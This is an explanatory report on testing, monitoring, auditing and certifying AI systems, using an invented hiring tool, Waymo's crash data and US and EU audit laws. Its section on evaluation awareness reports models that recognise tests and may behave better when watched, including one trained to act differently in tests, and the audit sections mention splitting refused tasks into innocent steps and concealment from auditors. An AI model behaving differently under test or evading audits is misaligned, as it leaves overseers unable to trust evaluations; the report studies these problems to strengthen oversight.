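Proof has advanced much faster for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the firm Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

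Nobody could read all of the AI's proofs, but Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that nobody has to, because a separate program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof. The checker is small and itself verified, so it doesn't matter how many mistakes the AI made along the way. This largely answers one of Littlewood and Strigini's two worries about proofs in 1993, that the proof itself might be wrong.

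Their other worry remains, because a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which the tests feed data into the libraries, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, in a model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. That is still far more than testing could offer, because it rules out any file within those limits that an attacker could use to crash a library. If a tester feeds a library a billion random files and none crashes it, the true rate of crashes for such files is probably below three in a billion, which still leaves room for the one file an attacker needs.

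The hiring tool also runs on ordinary software, and its maker could prove that the program never crashes on any CV below a certain size. The proof would still hold if the maker replaced the trained model with one that scored applicants at random. The code mostly specifies how to multiply and add the model's parameters. The tool's judgement of applicants depends on the values of those parameters, which come from training.

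The main obstacle is stating exactly what to prove, and a solver that handled larger networks would not remove it. Unlike "the program does not crash", the claim "the tool does not reject qualified applicants" has no exact meaning until someone defines "qualified" in a form that a computer can check for every possible CV. The invented company has no such definition, so it relies on two recruiters. With one, it could screen applicants directly and would not need the model.

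Some narrower promises can be proved. Ordinary code can partly enforce the company's rule that the tool never uses an applicant's age. A programmer can write a step that deletes the date of birth before the model receives the CV, and can prove that this step works on every CV that gives the date in a known format. But the model could still infer the applicant's age from the year she left school.

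## Checking that test results hold in real use

Suppose the invented hiring tool passes the largest test described above, with at most 12 wrong rejections among 386 qualified applicants in each group. The company can say with 95% confidence that the tool wrongly rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants in each group who are like those in the test. But the employer wants to know how the tool will treat next year's applicants. A larger sample reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct for differences between the test and real use.

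### Unrepresentative cases

The weakest assumption in the tool's safety case was that future applicants would resemble those in the test. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants with foreign degrees and 2% of all other qualified applicants. If 2% of the qualified applicants in the test had foreign degrees, the overall error rate was

0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 2.6%

At an employer where they make up 25%, the same tool has an error rate of

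0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 30% = 9%

The company can look for this problem by comparing the test applications with the employer's recent ones, for example by counting foreign degrees, career breaks and types of job. This only catches differences in features somebody thought to count. A trial at the employer is more reliable. The tool scores real applications for a few weeks, while recruiters judge them without seeing the scores. Levy and Perl concede that a certified failure rate no longer holds once real conditions differ materially from the tested ones, and a trial can show whether a difference is large enough to matter.

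### Leaked test questions

A model trained on the test questions may have memorized the answers. Suppose 30% of the applications in the company's test were also in the tool's training data, and the tool gets all of those right. If it wrongly rejects 7% of new qualified applicants, its measured error rate will be 0.7 × 7% = 4.9%, so it will appear to pass.

The usual sign of a leak is that a model does much better on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty. OpenAI checked for this when it built a second test of Astra from recently disclosed software flaws. The invented company could test its model on applications that arrived after training finished. It should also keep those applications from its developers until the end, because a team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes one test has indirectly leaked the answers.

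Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding badly written ones. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with standard AI tests, argues that benchmarks should meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as the models they measure. A tester can publish the method and some sample questions, keep the rest secret, and replace the secret questions regularly.

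### Sensitivity to wording

Levy and Perl write that small changes in formatting make leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. The figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which Perl co-wrote. *Beyond Benchmarks* tested 11 models on 160 harmful requests from an existing safety benchmark, each presented in 20 formats. Another AI model judged whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal.

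For most of the 11 models, the safety score was at least 5 points higher in the best format than in the worst. The largest gap was 20 points, for Mixtral 8x7B. All 11 models have downloadable weights and most are small, so calling them "leading" is inaccurate. Each gap is the difference between two average scores. The share of requests on which a model changed its answer could be larger, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

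Some of the gap may be chance, since the best and worst of 20 results would differ somewhat even if format had no effect. Stanovsky and colleagues tested for this and found a statistically significant difference in a median of 11 out of 45 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about two. The effect is therefore real, although most format changes made no detectable difference.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) provide some newer evidence on larger models in *EvalDetectBench*, a study of whether models can tell a test from real use. They showed GPT-5.4 records of two sets of realistic work tasks, all of them tests. The model identified a test at most 5% of the time when asked about the motive behind the exchange, but more than 89% of the time when asked where the exchange came from. The two questions differ slightly in meaning, so the gap isn't purely an effect of wording, but a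 tester who asked only the first would have reached a very different conclusion from one who asked only the second.

A tester can expose this weakness by presenting each case in several forms, like the CV variations in the RoMA example, and reporting the worst result along with the average.

Stanovsky and colleagues go further and want regulators to stop relying on benchmarks. They compare AI tests with crash tests. Engineers who see a car withstand a crash at 100 km/h can expect it to withstand slower ones, because they know which physical factors matter. Nobody has a comparable theory of which factors determine a language model's answer. This is a good reason not to apply a result beyond the kinds of cases tested. However, their experiment compared formats within a benchmark, not benchmark results with real use, so it does not show that benchmarks are useless for predicting how a model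 performs in real use.

### The system and the people who use it

A good model can still fail inside an employer's software, for example if the software passes on only the first page of each CV. To catch this, the company can send prepared CVs through the employer's installation and compare the scores with those the model gives directly. If a CV scores 71 directly but 38 through the installation, something in the installation is broken.

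Recruiters can cause a similar discrepancy without any fault in the software. The company tested the cut-off of 50 given in its instructions, but suppose a recruiter receives 300 applications and reads only those scoring 70 or above. If 3% of qualified applicants score below 50 and 15% score below 70, the recruiter wrongly rejects 15% of them, even though the test result is correct for a cut-off of 50.

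The employer's records of which applications recruiters opened would reveal this. To learn how much the ranking influences recruiters, the employer could give some of them the list in random order and compare their shortlists with the others'. This comparison matters because Stanovsky and colleagues would require human oversight of high-risk systems in place of benchmark results, and they acknowledge that the human may simply approve whatever the system recommends. Once applicants learn that software ranks them, many will rewrite their CVs to suit it, and the old test applications will no longer be typical.

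### Models that recognise a test

An AI model that can tell a test from real use may behave unusually well during the test, as a person may when an inspector is watching. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness". According to Li and colleagues, in 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests. Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% during training.

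Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored higher than the same company's older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models, which are even better at recognising tests if the trend has continued.

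A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when nobody asks, or change its behaviour if it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it studied. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being in a test. The ability to recognise tests is well established, but its effect on behaviour is less certain and probably varies between models.

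A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects somebody to check, or worse because it takes the situation for a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. Good behaviour in a safety test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use than it seems.

Under the sample-size rule from the previous section, a tester who sees no failures in 598 randomly chosen cases can normally conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.5%. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the cases as tests, only about 60 provide evidence about real use, and the tester doesn't know which ones. That is enough to support a limit of 5%.

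*A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, considers testing before release no longer enough by itself to hold developers to account.

Testers can measure how easily a model recognises each test and publish that figure beside the safety result, as Li and colleagues recommend. They can also build tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. The benefit of this is limited, because Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected how test-like it looked, even after they replaced the last nine messages. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity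 can also alter the activity linked to recognising tests and see whether the behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2025 experiment in which, after such a change, a model trained to behave differently in tests behaved as it did with real users.

A small model trained only to score CVs has little opportunity for any of this. A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model might do it, especially if the test applications look artificial. The trial at the employer is a good check for this too, because it uses real applications.

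### Watching a system after release

Even a test that matched real use perfectly would become outdated, and AI evaluation still happens mostly before release. Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where accident reporting is mandatory, and with medicine, where authorities collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale.

The hiring tool's worst errors are hard to see in use. A recruiter will notice at the interview if the tool has ranked an unsuitable applicant too highly, but if it rejects a suitable one, nobody at the employer may ever read the application. The employer therefore has to check some of the rejected applications.

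Suppose an employer uses the tool to score 1,000 applications a month, 300 of them from qualified people. If the tool wrongly gives low scores to 5% of qualified applicants, the low-scoring group will contain 15 of them, along with 385 unqualified applicants. A recruiter who reads 50 of these 400 applications at random will find about two from qualified people. If the error rate rises to 15%, the recruiter will find about five. An employer that investigates whenever the recruiter finds at least five would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months while the error rate stays at 5%, and would have about a 62% chance of noticing a rise to 15% within the first month.

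A check that takes less work is to watch for drift, a gradual change in the applications or the scores. If 40% of applicants scored below 50 in spring and 55% do in autumn, either the applicants have changed or the tool has. The change may be harmless, for instance if a badly worded advertisement attracted unsuitable people. Drift is a reason to test again, but it doesn't measure the error rate. Watching for drift can also miss a serious problem, because the tool could start rejecting older women and accepting more young men without changing the overall distribution of scores.

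The company's original claim lists the changes that void it. Monitoring can reveal other reasons to retest, such as clear drift or a serious complaint. A repair is also a reason to retest, because the software change may not have fixed the fault.

### Incident-reporting duties

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 26 requires employers and other deployers to monitor the systems they use. Two American state laws also require incident reports, but only from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

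| | AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Serious incidents, including death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
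| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | |
| Start | December 2027 in practice for hiring tools | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Because of the 2026 postponement, the provider of a hiring tool should not have to report anything under Article 73 before 2 December 2027. The Act's reporting duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk already apply.

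New York's deadline is by far the shortest of the three usual deadlines, which is useful if a dangerous model is already causing harm. For a hiring tool, the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. If the tool began to reject older women unlawfully, its provider would probably have to report a breach of fundamental rights. But a rise in its error rate from 5% to 15% for everybody might not count as a serious incident, though the monitoring under Article 72 should reveal it. The reporting period also starts only when the company knows about the incident, so a company that never reads rejected applications could overlook the harm for years and still comply with the deadline.

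### Waymo's average and its failures

Driverless cars have the best public safety data of any AI system in use, because US law requires their operators to report crashes. Waymo, a robotaxi company, publishes an analysis of 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. Crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody were 95% less frequent.

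The comparison group is all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. The comparison therefore measures Waymo's cars against existing traffic, not against a sober, attentive person or a professional taxi driver. Waymo says there are no suitable public data for a comparison with taxis. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

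Waymo also raises the human crash rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo did the analysis itself, but its methods come from peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

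The reduction varied by city and type of crash. Injury crashes were 90% less frequent than for human drivers in San Francisco and 65% less frequent in Los Angeles. Crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, but rear-end crashes were only 48% less frequent. Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Its total mileage is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to demonstrate human-level safety, and their figure assumed no deaths.

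Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven few miles on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a section of US Route 101 in California that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026) and banned it on 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* counts the California halt as Waymo's second there that year.

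Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in April and May (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The November recall covered 4,488 cars, which Waymo kept off freeways while it worked on a repair.

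According to Waymo, none of these 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have affected the 82% figure even if they had happened on city streets before June. If all 11 had injured someone and been counted, Waymo's cars would have been in about 193 injury crashes instead of 182. Human drivers would have been in about 1,023, so the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. A fault in a rare situation barely changes an average over hundreds of millions of miles, even if that fault could kill a road worker.

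Waymo's second November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

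Waymo said that by November 2025 it had updated all affected cars to stop them passing school buses with flashing red lights. A year later the US car safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, while Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. Both accounts can be true, since a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket.

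California's response matched the evidence fairly well. It left the cars on city streets, where their record is good, and banned them from freeways until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. More miles on city streets cannot demonstrate that, because the relevant measure is how many freeway closures the cars meet and how many of those they enter. By the zero-failure rule, the cars would have to meet about 3,000 closures without entering any to show, at 95% confidence, that they enter fewer than one in 1,000.

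## Choosing an auditor, the access they need and the depth of the audit

Unlike Waymo, the maker of a hiring tool rarely publishes data that outsiders can check, because the applications are private and the model is a trade secret. An employer who doubts the maker's test results therefore needs an auditor who is allowed to see the applications and the model.

### What an auditor does

Before the auditor sees any results, the auditor and the company agree on which claims to check and what evidence would support them. For the hypothetical hiring tool, the main claim is that wrong rejections stay within the 5% limit in each group.

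The contract should still let auditors widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected. Otherwise, an auditor hired only to count wrong rejections could do nothing about a folder of CVs left open to the internet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, recommends allowing this and letting auditors choose their own measures.

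To check the 5% claim, the auditor needs access to the version of the tool that employers use, the test applications and the recruiters' judgements. They also need to be able to question the staff who ran the test.

The auditor then repeats part of the company's test. Rerunning the tool is easy, but judging applications again takes recruiters' time, so the auditor checks only a sample. Suppose the tool wrongly rejected 20 of 394 qualified women aged 40 or over, which is too many to pass, and the company then relabelled eight of the 20 as unqualified. Its report would show 12 wrong rejections among 386, which just passes. If the records list 200 low-scoring women in this group as unqualified, and new recruiters judge a random 50 of them, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the eight. A single case could be an honest disagreement between recruiters, so the auditor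 would then have to check more applications.

Repeating the test shows only whether the company reported it correctly, so the auditor also runs new tests on applications the company has never seen. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's test material without permission. Auditors can also plant recognisable dummy entries in the material. If a later model reproduces one, the company has probably trained on the test.

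The auditor also compares written policy with practice. If the company's rules require a new test before every release, the auditor can pick several recent releases, look for a test report dated before each one, and ask the engineers what happens when a deadline is close.

Finally, the auditor reports the conclusion, the reasons for it and how much confidence it deserves, along with the scope of the audit and anything the company refused to show. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor decides the conclusion. The report should also list the changes that would make it out of date.

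### Auditing a whole company

An auditor can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the company that makes it. A developer might show the auditor its best-behaved public model while its staff use a riskier one internally, or loosen a filter a week after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, for example when a model refuses a harmful task but completes it once other software has split it into innocent-looking steps. Safeguards on a public service also offer little protection if thieves can copy the model from the company's servers and run it without them. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

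They therefore want audits of these companies to cover computing hardware and management as well as models. A company that cannot account for a large share of its computing may have used that share to train a model unknown to the auditor.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit of everything would be slow and expensive, so most audits will be narrower. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

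| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Some of the system's internals; unredacted safety cases, incident records and staff from several departments | The internals of every model; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Tamper-evident records of all computing; facilities, at short notice |
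| Methods | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; a few interviews | Repeating some company tests; harder attacks on safeguards; checking that the tested model is the one in use | Automatic monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Hardware checks; several independent teams; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its own rule for this release | The company has done no secret training above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
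| Can detect | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Collusion; sabotaged monitoring or hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |
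| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company secretly trains a second model without safeguards. An AAL-1 auditor, who relies heavily on the company's own statements, would not notice. An AAL-2 auditor probably wouldn't either, because auditors at that level assume the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 auditor should notice the missing computing time, unless the company has tampered with the records. An AAL-4 audit is meant to catch the company even then. Brundage and colleagues envision AAL-4 for uses such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

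An audit's AAL grades confidence in its findings, not how dangerous the system is. If an AAL-3 audit finds that a company's safeguards are very poor, readers should be more certain of the danger than if an AAL-1 audit had found the same. A harmless system might have only an AAL-1 audit because nobody thought a deeper one was worth paying for. Confidence and safety are easy to confuse, especially because most published reports will probably be favourable, since companies can usually fix problems before the auditor publishes.

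Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. The estimates are for auditing frontier developers, so they are little help in predicting what it would cost to audit a small hiring tool.

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026, if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, with heavy investment.

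The first of these judgements was safe because pilots had already taken place. AISI's tests of the Astra models resemble the technical half of an AAL-1 audit, although they covered only one kind of danger and did not examine OpenAI's decisions. The AAL-2 forecast is harder to check because it predicted what would be feasible, not what companies would do. No developer or auditor appears to have published an AAL-2 audit by early December 2026, so there is no public evidence that the forecast came true.

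### Why auditors need to see inside

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect and change the model's parameters and internal activity, and grey-box access is somewhere in between. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need white-box access, as well as documents about how the developer built and tested the model.

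Auditors with black-box access can find only the faults they think of testing for. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes a hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". An auditor who could only submit CVs might never try that word. An auditor with access to the model itself can calculate how strongly each word affects the score.

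White-box access also helps with general-purpose models. An auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break a safeguard, instead of guessing. They can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether it can do what it refuses to do. Both methods make the result more convincing when an audit finds no danger. Even with this access, an auditor may not understand the model, because nobody can tell what billions of parameters do just by reading them.

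Developers raise the serious objection that deep access could leak their secrets. Someone who steals a model with Astra's hacking abilities can run it without safeguards. An auditor who works for several competitors might also carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers. This team studies confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Auditors could work at the developer's offices on monitored computers, with each team seeing only part of the material, and face penalties for leaks. Secure software could let them test a model without being able to copy it. It can also protect the auditor by hiding the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried such a system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

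These measures make deep access safer, but a developer could still use confidentiality as an excuse to withhold information. If it does so without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

### Who pays the auditor

The company being audited usually pays the auditor and often chooses it too. A contract can forbid paying more for a favourable result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Companies can exploit this by looking for the least demanding auditor.

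Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, so that a company cannot make an auditor accept less access in order to get the work. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people to observe a cooling-off period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. An auditing firm should not depend on one client for much of its income. Rules in other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but this may be impractical with only a few frontier developers to audit.

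Few people understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build the models and own shares in those companies. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would therefore exclude many qualified people from audits. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let former employees do narrow technical work under somebody else's direction. That is a sensible compromise, provided that the lead auditor knows enough to challenge the specialists.

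None of this removes the basic conflict of interest as long as the company pays the auditor. At AAL-3 they would require a different source of funding, and they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry got used to the current arrangement.

Auditors also need oversight. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with the power to inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, an employer would have little way to tell a careful auditor from a lenient one, the same "market for lemons" problem that arises with hiring tools.

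### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and gender bias within the past year. They must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

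The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* explains that the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and that a result below 0.80 counts as a warning sign. The law requires an audit but does not require a particular score.

This measure can miss serious faults. In the invented example, the hiring tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified women aged 40 or over, but it accepts about 93.2% of all qualified women and 96.7% of all qualified men. The ratio is 0.96, well above 0.80, and the audit does not cover age. A tool that shuffled applications at random would score even higher, close to 1.

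Few employers published even this much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 373 employers without audit reports did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The study points out that employers have so much discretion over whether the law applies to them that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

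Columbia News Service describes the duty as applying to employers that rely solely on AI to screen applicants. The city's rules are somewhat wider and also cover tools whose score counts for more than any other factor. But an employer whose recruiters see the ranking and then decide for themselves can argue that it needs no audit. Under the EU's AI Act, recruiters' freedom to overrule the hiring tool does not change its risk class.

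Employers also had little reason to publish audits. The fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, while publishing bad results could help a rejected applicant sue. Columbia News Service reports that the law made some employers wary of using such tools, which would reduce the number of audits without anyone breaking the law.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that the city had trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing. Applicants to these employers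 often did not know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain.

When the city checked 32 companies, it found one compliance issue, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones in the same group, according to AI Audits USA. The city has since promised to enforce the law more actively. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* puts the Comptroller's review period at July 2023 to June 2025, so the findings don't show whether the city has kept that promise.

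More inspections would help, but they would not settle which employers the law covers. The city could instead require every large employer to declare whether it uses software to score applicants, so that a missing declaration would be a violation anyone could see.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois avoided much of this problem by regulating a few large companies. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer cannot avoid the law by claiming that humans make the final decision.

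The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits start a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require such audits.

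The auditor must have relevant expertise and access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may insist that the auditor read these materials on the developer's premises and take no copies. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

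The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law's audit provisions set no cooling-off period and no limit on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, and they create no body to oversee auditors. General auditing standards, which the law requires auditors to follow, may fill some of these gaps.

The larger limitation is that the auditor only checks whether the developer has obeyed the law's requirements, which include writing a safety framework and following it. The developer sets its own capability thresholds in that framework, so a company with lax thresholds could follow them and get a clean report. The law also doesn't specify an assurance level or require the auditor to run new tests on a model. An auditor could probably comply by reading documents and interviewing staff, so readers will have to check each report's methods section to see how deep the audit went.

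*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. The maximum first fine is about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, and at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the law covers. Publicity may matter more to these companies than the fine.

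The technology trade group CCIA has argued that no credible market for independent AI audits exists yet, as Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports. A shortage of good auditors is a danger because a company that must hire one by a deadline may hire someone incompetent. But few firms will train auditors unless companies are required to buy audits, and the delay until 2028 gives firms some time to train them.

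### State-licensed verification organisations

Another proposal is for governments to license the auditors. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for this, calls them independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the scheme in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set safety standards, IVOs would compete to check AI systems against them, and AI companies would choose whether to take part. A company that passed would get a trusted mark and more certainty about its legal position.

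California has gone furthest. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The framework is voluntary for AI companies, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

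The other law, AB 1405, is stricter on auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and that only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law from then on. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, fearing that California's standards would differ from national and international ones.

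An early draft of SB 813 gave companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The summary of the final law in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) doesn't include this presumption. Without it, injured people don't have to argue against a carelessly issued certificate, but the companies with the most to hide have little reason to take part.

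Other proposals were less advanced in late 2026:

| Place | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | A state agency would license IVOs | The state ordered a feasibility study instead, due on 1 November 2026 |
| Connecticut | A voluntary pilot programme | Passed by the legislature in 2026 |
| United States | Federally licensed IVOs would oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk | Discussion draft of 4 June 2026 |

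A bill before the Virginia General Assembly (2026) proposed the state's licensing plan, and the policy tracker PRIA describes the study that replaced it. Fathom announced the Connecticut vote. The federal draft goes beyond a voluntary mark. Fathom explains that an IVO would have to notify the US Attorney General if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat. The government could then go to court.

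Licensing gives the state a way to punish bad auditors, which Illinois lacks. But competition among IVOs could bring back the shopping problem, because the easiest way to win a client is to promise a lenient examination. A regulator could counter this by re-examining some of the systems each IVO has passed and withdrawing the licences of those that missed serious faults. The regulator would need its own experts and the same access to the models that the auditors had.

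## Certifying a system and reading a certificate

Most employers will never commission an audit of a hiring tool. They will see a certificate, or just a logo in the seller's brochure, and have to work out what it is worth. They can ask six questions about it:

- What did the certifier examine? It could be a model, a whole system or the company behind it.
- Against which standard? "Certified trustworthy AI" means little until the seller names a published document with requirements in it.
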